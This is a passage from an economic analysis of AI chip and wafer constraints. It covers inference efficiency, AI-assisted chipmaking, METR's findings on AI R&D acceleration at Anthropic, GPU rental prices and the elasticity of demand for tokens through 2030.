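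The first estimates apply to a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough, while Zhu's covers the range of models on sale. Many customers are probably somewhere between the two. Zhu could not tell whether the cost of a finished task had risen or fallen, because he had only one measurement of how many tokens each model used.

The threefold annual gain is the most useful figure for assessing the wafer limit. It exceeds the growth in the computing power of new AI chips, which Epoch AI puts at 2.5-fold a year, and software can also deliver it on old chips. But the gain applies when the quality of the result stays the same. At that rate, it would take about four years to offset the extra tokens that a coding agent needs compared with a chat.

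### From weeks to months

An operator can change its serving software within weeks, while a new model takes months to train and test. The waits in this table are rough:

| Change | What it improves | Usual wait |
|---|---|---|
| Fuller batches | Computing per chip | Days to weeks |
| Fewer bits per weight | Computing per chip | Weeks, including accuracy tests |
| Speculative decoding | Computing per chip | Weeks, or months if the small model needs training |
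| Storing context | Computing per token | Weeks |
| Sending easy tasks to cheap models | Computing per token, on average | Weeks |
| Shorter reasoning | Tokens per task | Days for a lower effort setting, months for new training |
| Distillation | Computing per token | Months |
| Mixture-of-experts model | Computing per token | Many months, since the developer usually trains a new model |

Even the slowest of these improvements to models and software can arrive before a chip whose design starts at the same time. Customers may take longer to adopt a new model than its developer took to release it, because they have to test it on their own work and rewrite their prompts.

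### How much is left to save

Several of these methods work only once. An operator that already stores nearly all its context can save little more by storing the rest, and a model that already uses 4-bit weights can gain little more from lower precision. The venture capital firm a16z was already unsure in 2024 whether lower precision would keep delivering gains. Epoch AI says models below some size probably can't be good general agents, however well their developers distill them.

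Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold two years later. This slowdown applies to each score as it ages, while new models keep reaching new scores whose cost then drops quickly. A more worrying sign is that the price per token at constant capability in Zhu's data did not fall at all between January and July 2026. Chips were scarce and GPU rents were rising in those months, so providers may have needed less computing without lowering their prices. Seven months of list prices are not enough to tell whether that happened or efficiency stopped improving.

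The best models may benefit least from efficiency gains, depending on whether the buyer wants a particular score or the newest record. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year for the highest group of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. But the cost of running the best model on a benchmark rose between 3- and 18-fold a year, because developers used larger models and longer reasoning to get the last few points. This matters for wafers because much of the work that AI companies want to sell needs the best models.

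Cheap models are also furthest behind on the longest jobs. Ergo passed 20.5% of Amazon's very long tasks, compared with 60.1% for Opus 5.5 and 72.6% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A company with tasks like these can't save much by switching to Ergo, though better batching and stored context help the large models too.

The choice of model greatly affects how much work a fixed stock of chips can do. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* summarizes an estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models. With cheap models, the upper bound is nearly 2 billion, about twelve times as many on the same memory, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. This gain applies only to work that the cheap models can do.

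## Whether AI could speed up chipmaking itself

AI could also do some of the engineering that the other responses depend on. Chip designers, fab planners and the people who look for defects work largely with data and software, where AI agents are strongest. If AI did this work faster, chipmakers would produce more chips, those chips would run more AI, and that AI could improve chipmaking further.

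### The optimistic case

Forethought, a research organization that studies rapid AI progress, describes three feedback loops: AI can improve AI software, improve chip technology so that each chip does more, and help factories produce more chips. Its researchers argue that each loop could speed itself up. They expect the two hardware loops to start more slowly than the software loop but to remain possible even if software gains run out.

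Small improvements in chipmaking could have large effects:

- **Yield:** Raising the yield from 70% to 77% gives 10% more working chips from the same wafers.
- **Machine time:** If EUV machines ran 95% of the time instead of the 90% Patel assumes, the roughly 340 machines expected by the end of 2026 would do the work of 19 more. That is over a quarter of what ASML can build in a year.
- **Design:** Suppose a new chip produces three times as many tokens per wafer as the old one. If it arrives six months early, the extra tokens equal a full year's output of the old design.

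None of these gains needs a new building, and the gain from an earlier design is the largest by far.

The other half of the feedback loop, in which more chips speed up chipmaking, is weaker. Chip engineering probably needs only a small part of the world's AI computing, and a chipmaker can afford to outbid most other users for it. Making 10% more chips would therefore do little to improve the AI used in fabs, while a more capable model would help much more.

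Dean expected AI to do little to speed up chipmaking by 2027, even in a forecast built around very fast AI progress. He thought AI would raise the efficiency of the average new chip to 2.4 times that of an H100, instead of 2.2 times on the existing trend. This 9% gain would come mostly from specialized inference chips. He expected AI companies to use their automated researchers mainly for other work.

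### What AI already does for chipmakers

Chip designers rely on software from three main suppliers, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens. All three now sell AI agents that operate this software, according to *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026). The suppliers define "autonomous" differently, and their agents still depend on the older tools. Synopsys planned to make its platform of seven specialized agents generally available by the end of 2026, according to *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026). It was also working with OpenAI on a model that would run design tools itself, according to *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* (Uko, 2026).

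The boldest estimate comes from Siemens, a supplier of chip design software, which says AI can make chip design up to ten times faster, according to Design & Reuse's *Siemens EDA Says AI Can Cut Chip Design Time*. Even if that held for a whole accelerator, the total speedup would be smaller because the chip still has to be manufactured. If design takes 15 months and making the first accelerators takes another six, cutting design to a month and a half reduces the total from 21 months to 7.5, which is 2.8 times faster. A serious flaw in the first samples would add more time, because new wafers with the corrected design would have to go through the whole fabrication process.

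Lithography software has also become faster. Before a chipmaker can make a mask, computers have to calculate how to distort the pattern so that the light prints the right shape. In 2024 Nvidia reported that its cuLitho software did this 45 to 60 times faster in tests with TSMC. Most of the gain came from moving the calculation to GPUs, and Nvidia said that AI methods could double the speed again. Chipmakers get their masks sooner as a result, but processing each wafer still takes the same amount of time.

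In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its coding agent, AlphaEvolve, had simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU. But the gains DeepMind measured were in software. Better scheduling recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide, and one of the core programs used to train its models ran 23% faster.

Fabs also use AI, for example to recognize defects in images of wafers, so today's yields already include some of its benefit. There is good evidence that AI speeds up particular steps, but little evidence that it has increased the number of accelerators the world makes.

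### A fab engineer's case against a large effect

An engineer who develops AI models for a Samsung fab in the United States has made the most detailed argument that AI would speed up chipmaking only slightly. He supposes that AI could suddenly do all digital office work at ten times human speed. By his estimate, this would raise the growth rate of chip capacity by 20–30% over the next two to three years. Advanced chip capacity would grow by 16.8–18.2% a year instead of 14%, and capacity for chips of all kinds by 8.4–9.1% instead of 7%.

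He thinks AI could find the causes of defects, plan fabs and their construction, train technicians and remove nearly every delay in engineering work. But he argues that the remaining steps take a fixed amount of physical time.

A wafer can take months to go through a fab, and engineers need finished wafers to learn what went wrong. They can't simulate the result well enough, because thousands of steps affect each other. For example, a change in step 50 may cause a defect in step 350. Some defects appear only when the fab runs a thousand wafers a day, and the sensors may miss others. Reaching a good yield on a leading process has historically taken one to two years.

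Fabs and their machines also take a long time to build. Concrete needs about a month to reach full strength. Workers can't install equipment until the structure is finished, and then they have to run the equipment for weeks or months to expose faults that develop over time. An EUV machine takes four to five months to assemble, or seven to nine including installation at the fab. ASML's suppliers also have to expand before ASML can.

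He thinks capable humanoid robots would change little. Advanced fabs already move and process wafers automatically, so people mostly do maintenance and repairs. A robot that fitted the wrong seal to a $300 million machine could cause enormous losses, and chipmakers would want months of testing before they trusted one. Technicians are in short supply, but entry-level training can take as little as eight to ten weeks.

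### How well the numbers hold up

The engineer's 14% baseline looks low compared with the industry's plans for 2026 to 2028. ASML's expansion would increase the number of EUV machines by about 25% a year, and TSMC expects to more than double its N2 capacity in 2027. The comparison isn't exact, because the baseline also covers 7 nm lines, which are growing more slowly. But the lines that matter most for new accelerators will probably grow faster than 14%.

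If AI raised the growth rate by 20–30% from a higher baseline, it would add more capacity:

| Yearly growth without the AI | With it | Extra capacity after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 16.8–18.2% | 8–11% |
| 25% | 30–32.5% | 12–19% |

The 20–30% figure is the engineer's guess, based on his experience and his reading about how long fabs take to expand. He is fairly confident about the physical bottlenecks but much less confident about what such an AI could do.

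The guess can be compared with a simple formula. If office work takes up a share f of the time needed to expand production, and AI does it ten times faster, then:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ 10)

A speed-up of 1.2 to 1.3 means that office work's share of the total time, f, is between about 19% and 26%. If that share were half, expansion would go 1.8 times faster. So his estimate is reasonable if physical work takes up about three quarters of the time or more. That is plausible for a fab under construction, but less so for a company that is still deciding what to build, designing it and negotiating with suppliers.

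His post also gives ASML's output as about 65 EUV machines a quarter in some places and 65 a year in another. The yearly figure is right, and it strengthens his case because ASML is a tighter bottleneck at 65 machines a year than at 260.

### Which of the reasons survive

Some physical delays postpone extra output without limiting how large it can become. A fab with a 20-week process still finishes wafers every day, and ASML can assemble many machines at once if it has the parts, staff and space. Concrete curing is the least important of these delays, because one month is a small part of a fab's construction time.

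The long processing time matters most for yield learning, which takes one to two years, or roughly three to six rounds of trial wafers at about three rounds a year. AI can't shorten a round by much, but it might help engineers learn more from each one. If they reached the same yield after four rounds instead of six, they would save about eight months. This applies mainly to new processes, since engineers at a new N3 fab can copy much of what was learned at older ones.

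The supplier argument is the strongest. AI can analyze the shape of a mirror, but Zeiss's few specialists still have to make each one. The engineer says he would change his mind if AI helped ASML go from 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML's plan would take it to about 110 in 2028, a third of that increase, without the kind of AI he imagines. Part of the planned growth comes from better use of existing cleanrooms, so some of the apparent physical limit was organizational.

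He may underestimate what AI could do with equipment that chipmakers already own. His growth rates are for capacity, which is normally measured in wafers, so they don't count the extra chips from a better yield or the extra tokens from a better design. Running machines for longer and exposing wafers faster would also raise output while depending less on ASML's suppliers. For the next few years, AI will probably add more inference through these improvements than by helping to build fabs.

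Over a decade, his case is weaker, because AI could help design machines that are easier to manufacture or a different way to print fine patterns. Either could remove a bottleneck that now looks fixed. But chipmakers would still have to develop, test and install the new equipment, so this could hardly affect output before 2030.

### AI research can improve without a new factory

AI can speed up AI research without new fabs or more mirrors for lithography machines. A researcher can test a better training method on chips that are already installed, and the resulting model can run on the same chips.

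The best public evidence comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and holding about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

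The published part of the evidence relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

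METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this guess well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured the effect of a better model directly in a smaller experiment. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, and METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models to use. People using the newer one, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. The experiment was a pilot with a single task, but the task is relevant because a faster program does the same work with less chip time.

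Researchers have to become much more than twice as productive to double the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her reasoning has three steps:

- A model's capabilities depend on both training computing and algorithms. If training computing keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
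- Researchers need chips to test their ideas. If labor and computing for experiments matter equally, labor has to rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
- The easiest ideas go first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more labor over time. Cotra's rough estimate of the speed-up needed by now is 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times, which is close to her estimate but is weak evidence by itself.

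This is about the same as the tenfold speed-up the Samsung engineer imagines. In AI research, a speed-up of that size goes with a doubling of the rate of progress, while in chipmaking he expects it to raise the growth of capacity by 20–30%.

The gap is even wider for inference. Efficiency gains already cut the cost of a fixed result about threefold a year. If AI doubled that pace, the yearly gain would be ninefold, and after one year the same chips would do three times as much work as at the old pace. At 1.4 times the old pace, the yearly gain would be 4.7-fold, and the chips would do about 1.6 times as much work. The engineer's faster growth adds only 2–4% to advanced chip capacity in a year. However, METR measured capabilities rather than efficiency, and the two may not speed up equally. Developers may also use better algorithms to train larger models that need more computing per token.

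### Whether scarce chips slow the research

Researchers run their experiments on the same kinds of chips that serve customers. Dean forecasts that in 2027 the leading AI company will use 35% of its computing for research experiments but only 6% to run its AI researchers. If that is roughly right, the computing available for experiments limits research more than the number of AI researchers does.

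Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI has received credit for work that chips did. He uses this model:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research computing^0.45

If labor becomes ten times as productive, progress speeds up 3.5 times with the same computing and ten times if computing also rises tenfold. A company whose researchers have become more productive therefore has a strong reason to give them more chips. If both inputs rise by the same factor, AI accounts for 55% of their combined effect. Applying that share to METR's 80% gives 44% for AI and 36% for research computing.

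METR was confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause the acceleration, but that does not rule out growth in computing for experiments. Tadepalli's calculation also assumes that the price of computing does not rise as a company buys more. That is doubtful during a shortage, when extra chips for research have to come from training or from paying customers. If Anthropic added fewer chips than the calculation implies, AI accounts for more of the acceleration. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish how they allocate their computing, which would help settle this.

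The evidence on whether chips are holding research back is mixed. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). One Anthropic researcher said they were now "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute," according to *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (Barlark, 2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post.

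These statements can both be true, because even if chips limit how many ideas a researcher tests, Anthropic can loosen that limit for a year by buying more chips or moving some from other work. AI companies as a group can't do this while the supply of new chips is fixed, since any extra chips one company gets leave fewer for the others.

A standard economic model of research shows what could happen over a longer period. Let A be the quality of algorithms and E the computing used for experiments:

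growth rate of A = constant × E^λ ÷ A^β

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. A can keep growing at a steady rate only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so its long-run growth rate is λ ÷ β times that of E. If research computing grows half as fast, algorithms eventually improve half as fast.

In the earlier example of constant chip output, the world's stock of chips grew by 50% in the first year and 25% in the third. If research kept the same share of the stock and growth then stayed at 25%, algorithms would eventually improve only about 55% as fast as if research computing grew by 50% a year. This version of the model leaves out labor, so it overstates the slowdown if AI researchers keep getting better at choosing which experiments to run.

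## Higher prices, more inference, and whether demand absorbs the gains

Until new fabs open, an AI company that wants more chips usually has to outbid someone else. Higher bids add almost no wafers in the short run, but they change which chips stay in service, who uses them and for how many hours a day. Prices are also some of the best evidence on whether more efficient models ease the shortage or just create more demand.

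### What an old chip rents for

Nvidia's H100 is the easiest chip to follow because so many companies rent it out. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes an H100 price index based on a survey of buyers and neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs). Longport reports the index for one-year contracts, Patel describes deals he had seen, and EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares two prices from October.

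| Date | Price per H100 per hour | Type of price |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contracts |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contracts |
| March 2026 | Up to $2.40 | Contracts of two to three years, signed by AI companies |
| October 2026 | $2.74 | Completed rentals at neoclouds |
| October 2026 | $3.53 | Advertised on-demand prices |

These prices measure different things, so they don't form a single series. The price of one-year contracts rose 38% in five months. The price of completed rentals in October was 4.6% higher than a month earlier, despite a small fall in the last week. Advertised prices were higher than both, probably because large customers negotiate discounts.

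Rents kept rising in November. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports monthly increases of 4.4% for the A100, 6.7% for the H100 and 10.9% for the B200, a Blackwell GPU.

If chips were plentiful, an H100 would get cheaper as better chips arrived. Patel estimates that it would rent for about $1 an hour once Blackwell was available in very large numbers and $0.70 once Rubin was. Owning and running an H100 costs $1.40 an hour over five years, so the owner would lose 40 cents an hour at a rent of $1 but makes $1.34 at $2.74. The rent is higher because customers can't get enough new chips and so pay for an old one according to what its output is worth to them.

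Prices have risen less for longer contracts, which suggests that renters expect some relief. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reports that between May and November 2026 the B200's price rose 28% for immediate rental, 22% for 12-month contracts and 14% for 24-month contracts. In April, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), some companies were so worried about future supply that they paid more than the on-demand price for long contracts.

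### Who gains from long contracts

Rising rental prices affect only part of the market at any time. Patel says more than 98% of the computing capacity CoreWeave rents out is on contracts of over three years, so the company can charge the higher price only for new capacity and for capacity whose contracts have expired.

Customers who signed early keep their lower prices. An AI company that rents 100,000 H100s at $2 an hour pays $648 million a year less than one that rents them at $2.74. In March 2026 Patel thought OpenAI had this kind of advantage over Anthropic. OpenAI had signed very large contracts while investors doubted that it could pay for them. Anthropic had committed to less because it feared going bankrupt if its revenue fell short. When its revenue rose sharply, it had to turn to cloud companies it would previously have avoided, or let Amazon, Google and Microsoft run its models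 in return for a share of the revenue.

Patel still expected Anthropic to go from 2–2.5 gigawatts in March to five or six by the end of the year, with OpenAI slightly ahead. Paying late therefore raised Anthropic's costs more than it reduced its supply of chips.

Chips under long contracts can still move to more valuable uses if customers can sublet them. A startup that pays $2 an hour for an H100 owes that money whether or not it uses the chip. If it could sublet the chip for $2.74 an hour, it would gain by doing so whenever its own work on the chip is worth less than that.

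### Charging more, rationing and filling idle hours

An AI company without enough chips can raise its prices or ration usage by lowering subscription limits, making free users wait, or sending some requests to a smaller model. Usage limits are simple and keep a subscription's price stable, but they block valuable requests as readily as trivial ones. With a price per token, customers choose which requests are worth paying for.

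TSMC also rations wafers, because it prices them below what AI companies would pay. Chiam and colleagues say that in 2026 TSMC clearly favored AI customers over makers of consumer electronics. AI chips are larger and earn TSMC more, and the big AI companies had committed to buying computing for years ahead. Other customers had to sell their existing products for longer or move to N2 early.

By the summer of 2026, much of the rationing was happening inside the companies that buy AI. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that employers were setting cheaper models as the default for their staff. Amazon and Meta had scrapped leaderboards that ranked employees by token use, and Microsoft had canceled subscriptions to Anthropic's coding agent.

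Off-peak discounts can also put idle chips to use. Suppose a data center is fully busy for eight hours a day and 40% busy for the other sixteen, or 60% on average. If a discount in the quiet hours attracts jobs that can wait, such as summarizing a company's archive, and raises use in those hours to 80%, average use rises to 87% and the same chips produce 44% more tokens. The gain is smaller for a company that already runs training or experiments in those hours.

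### Moving chips from research to customers

AI companies could also serve customers with the chips they use for training and experiments. When customers are waiting, a company loses the sales it could have made with each of those chips.

By Patel's figures, Anthropic would need about $40 billion of computing a year, or four gigawatts at $10 billion each, to add $60 billion of annual revenue at the profit margin reported in early 2026. Using a gigawatt for research therefore costs $10 billion a year in rent and forgoes $15 billion in sales. The lost sales may be larger. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If that expense covers all of its computing, every dollar spent on computing brought in at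 least $1.82, compared with $1.50 in Patel's estimate.

AI companies publish little about how they divide their computing. Dean forecasts that in 2027 the leading company will use 35% of its computing for experiments and 6% for running AI researchers, leaving 59% for training, customers and everything else. The share for experiments alone would be a large reserve.

Take an invented company with five gigawatts, three for research and training and two for customers. It moves one gigawatt to customers, which raises its inference by 50% at once and cuts its research computing by a third. In Tadepalli's model, progress depends on research computing to the power of 0.45, so the company's progress slows to (2/3)^0.45, or 83% of its old pace. If its efficiency would otherwise have tripled every year, it now improves 2.5-fold:

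| Inference, with today's level as 1 | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| One gigawatt moved to customers | 1.5 | 3.7 | 9.4 | 23 |

The company produces more for a little over two years and less after that. It loses less if it can copy other companies' discoveries, unless all the companies cut research together. It loses more if customers leave because its models have fallen behind.

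Anthropic seems unlikely to cut research much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's stock market filing as saying that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it would lose to its rivals if the plan failed. A company that believes this will give up a lot of sales to keep its experiments running.

### Whether expensive computing favors the best models

In his interview with Patel, Dwarkesh suggested that a shortage of chips should push customers toward the best models. He was applying the Alchian–Allen effect from economics. If a good apple costs $2 and a mediocre one $1, a $1 tariff on each raises the prices to $3 and $2. The good apple then costs 1.5 times as much as the mediocre one instead of twice as much, so more people choose it.

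Patel applied this to two of Anthropic's models. Suppose an H100 can produce a million tokens an hour of Opus, the better model, or two million of Sonnet. He said that a rise in the chip's hourly rent from $2 to $3 would narrow the price gap between the models. But the cost of a million tokens would rise from $2 to $3 for Opus and from $1 to $1.50 for Sonnet, so Opus would still cost twice as much.

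The effect requires both models to use a similar amount of computing per task, with the better one costing more for some other reason, such as a higher profit margin:

| Computing and margin per task | Better model | Cheaper model | Price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same computing, before | $1 + $2 = $3 | $1 + $0.50 = $1.50 | 2 |
| Same computing, after rents double | $2 + $2 = $4 | $2 + $0.50 = $2.50 | 1.6 |
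| Better model needs twice as much, before | $2 + $1 = $3 | $1 + $0.50 = $1.50 | 2 |
| Better model needs twice as much, after rents double | $4 + $1 = $5 | $2 + $0.50 = $2.50 | 2 |

Dwarkesh's version is therefore sound if customers pay mostly for quality, and it is strongest where a weak model wastes compute on failed attempts.

In March Patel said that nearly all use and revenue went to the best models. But in later data from Ramp, a platform that companies use to manage their spending, the most advanced models' share of usage fell from about 53% in early August to 45% in September. Their share of spending then rose slightly, from 67.7% to 69.5% in October (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). The effect may have had little chance to appear, because the higher rents mostly didn't reach customers, who were paying less and less per token.

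### Whether efficiency creates its own demand

In the 19th century, the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that using coal more efficiently would increase Britain's coal use. Many people expect the same of AI. If generating a token takes less computing, tokens become cheaper, and customers may buy so many more that serving them takes more chips than before.

Whether that happens depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. With an elasticity of 1.5, a 1% price cut increases purchases by about 1.5%. If efficiency improves by a factor e, prices fall by the same factor and the elasticity is ε, then:

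- tokens wanted rise by a factor of e^ε
- computing wanted changes by a factor of e^(ε − 1)

Above an elasticity of 1, greater efficiency raises the demand for computing, and below 1 it reduces it. For a threefold improvement:

| Elasticity | Tokens wanted | Computing wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 times as many | 42% less |
| 1 | 3 times as many | No change |
| 1.5 | 5.2 times as many | 73% more |

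This calculation assumes that companies can get as many chips as they want. Under a wafer limit they can't, so the same chips simply produce three times as many tokens, and prices adjust until customers want exactly that many:

| Elasticity | Tokens produced | Price per token | Rent per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 times as many | Falls by 89% | Falls by 67% |
| 1 | 3 times as many | Falls by 67% | No change |
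| 1.5 | 3 times as many | Falls by 52% | Rises by 44% |

So while the number of chips is fixed, efficiency triples the amount of inference whatever the elasticity of demand. The elasticity determines whether chips become cheaper to rent. Both sides of the dispute are partly right in the last row, where customers get three times as many tokens at half the price, yet AI companies compete harder for chips than before.

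The same result helps explain 2026, when token prices fell and chip rents rose. Chips are rented by the hour, so an AI company can afford to pay higher rents and charge less per token if each chip produces enough tokens an hour. If rents rise by 28% and token prices fall by 41%, a chip has to produce 2.2 times as many tokens an hour for rent to take the same share of revenue. New software alone had probably raised Blackwell's output by at least that much in less than two years, and smaller models need fewer chips per token. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, takes the price changes to mean that AI companies were losing more and more money, but Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year.

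### What token sales show

The best recent data comes from two measures, each covering a single month. Kharazian reports that in October the average price per token on Ramp fell by 21% and AI spending rose by 1.65%, so token use must have risen by about 29%. EconoTimes gives the changes in price, spending and token use for November, but doesn't name the source of the data.

| | Price per token | Tokens | Spending | Implied elasticity |
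|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, October | −21% | +29% | +1.65% | 1.1 |
| EconoTimes, November | −39% | +79% | +8% | 1.2 |

Both elasticities are just above 1, but they are probably too high because AI use was also growing for other reasons, such as better models and new customers. If tokens on Ramp would have grown by 10% without the price cut, the elasticity falls to 0.7. But customers need time to build new products around cheaper tokens, so they may respond more strongly over a year than in a month.

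Average prices also fall when customers switch to cheaper models, even if no model's price changes. EconoTimes found increased use of two such models, from the Chinese companies Tencent and DeepSeek. These probably need much less computing per token than the most advanced models, so processing 79% more tokens would have required far less than a 79% increase in chips.

The two sources also cover very different groups of buyers. EconoTimes says spending grew by 40% in October, while Ramp recorded 1.65%. Phillips (2026) cautions in *The AI boom has a new complication* that no single token price captures all activity.

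In Ramp's longer record, the price per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September. OpenAI had cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%, and Anthropic had also cut prices. The top 1% of spenders, who provide about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, reduced their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. That spending rose 9% in October, to a median of $10,200 a month. Even so, Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, said in November that the heaviest users were slowing their spending the most.

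The median firm spent $16.32 per employee, or about 1/600 as much. That gap could mean that spending has a lot of room to grow, or that AI isn't worth much more to most firms yet. There were some signs of new uses. Customer service teams' share of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, though Kharazian expects these teams to rely on cheap, fast models.

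Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's very rapid revenue growth also slowed in the third quarter, and expects it to pick up again in the fourth. The combined evidence suggests an elasticity of demand of around 1 in late 2026, at which better efficiency would have little effect on chip rents.

### Supply and demand through 2030

Inference can grow through more wafers, better chips and more efficient software, and the three growth rates multiply:

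| Yearly growth factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers for AI | 1.25 | 1.4 | 1.55 |
| Inference per wafer from better chips | 1.35 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Software efficiency | 1.4 | 2 | 3 |
| Inference from each year's new chips | 2.4 | 4.5 | 9.3 |
| Total growth over four years | 31-fold | 400-fold | 7,500-fold |

The low wafer figure is Dean's forecast for chip production once wafers became the limit. At the high figure, AI would go from 22 gigawatts of chips in 2026 to nearly 130 in 2030. For chips, the low figure is Dean's estimate of yearly progress, and the high one is the 15-fold gain per die from Hopper to Rubin, spread over four years. The low and high software figures are the lower end and the central estimate from Gundlach and colleagues' analysis of open models.

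The high case is too optimistic because the 15-fold gain already includes some software improvements. "Inference" here means tokens of constant quality, so the number of tokens will grow more slowly if developers use the savings to run larger models or longer reasoning.

Software affects the result most. Moving from its low estimate to its high one multiplies inference in the fourth year by 21, compared with 4.8 for chips and 2.4 for wafers. Even if the number of fabs TSMC will build were known exactly, a forecast of inference in 2030 could still be off by a factor of 100.

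Published forecasts differ partly because they measure different things:

| Forecast | Yearly growth | What grows |
|---|---|---|
| Dean, through 2027 | 2.25-fold | The world's stock of AI computing power |
| Dean, after 2027 | 1.25-fold | Chip production |
| TSMC, 2024–2029 | Almost 1.6-fold | Its revenue from AI accelerators |
| Evercore ISI, 2027–2028 | 1.5-fold | Google's TPU sales to outside customers |
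| Stanford, no fixed years | 4.1-fold | Demand for computing |

Evercore ISI forecasts that those sales will rise from $75 billion to $113 billion, EconoTimes reports. Forecasts of chip production and chip revenue all imply growth by a factor of between 1.25 and 1.6. The outlier is an online calculator from a Stanford course, whose default settings assume that demand for computing grows by 310% a year and chip production by 45%. It uses Epoch AI's data but is, by its own description, a teaching toy rather than a forecasting model.

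Wafers and chip design together would increase computing 1.7-fold a year in the low case and 3.1-fold in the high case, both short of the calculator's 4.1-fold. Software closes the gap in the middle case. But the 4.1-fold figure can only describe growth in the computing customers would want if prices didn't rise, because they can't for long use more than the world's chips supply. The calculator doesn't include prices.

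Elasticity provides a better test. In the middle case, better chips and software make a token 3.2 times cheaper to produce each year, if the cost per wafer's worth of chips stays the same. Supply grows 4.5-fold. If token prices fall in line with costs, demand has to grow as follows to absorb the whole supply:

| Elasticity | Growth in demand from lower prices | Growth still needed from new uses and better models |
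|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 2.5-fold a year |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 1.4-fold a year |
| 1.5 | 5.7-fold | None, because demand already exceeds supply |

At an elasticity of 1, chips would stay scarce if new uses and better models raised demand by more than 40% a year, the rate at which wafer supply grows. That looks quite possible given how little the median firm spends on AI.

The largest buyers have planned for more than that. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google might together want 156 gigawatts of new chips in 2030, about seven times what N3 could supply to all AI companies in 2026. That is growth of at least 63% a year.

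Anthropic has also made large compute commitments, which Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a lower total. At $10–13 billion to rent a gigawatt for a year, $567 billion would pay for 44 to 57 gigawatt-years. Spread over five years, that is an average of 9 to 11 gigawatts, about twice what Patel expected Anthropic to have at the end of 2026.

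### The case that demand falls short

In late 2026 some chips became hard to rent out. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes an oversupply that had appeared within weeks. *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic had returned chips and that SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwell chips by 29%, from $15.50 to about $11. In December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that some startups seemed to have rented more than they needed.

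These reports conflict with the rising rents that Silicon Data and EconoTimes recorded for November. An index of completed rentals leaves out unrented servers, and a monthly average reacts slowly to a change in the last two weeks of the month. SpaceX may also have started from an unusually high price. Parekh says part of the new supply came from American restrictions on Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. That shifts chips between customers and isn't evidence of lower demand for AI. Rents in early 2027 should show whether the excess supply was temporary.

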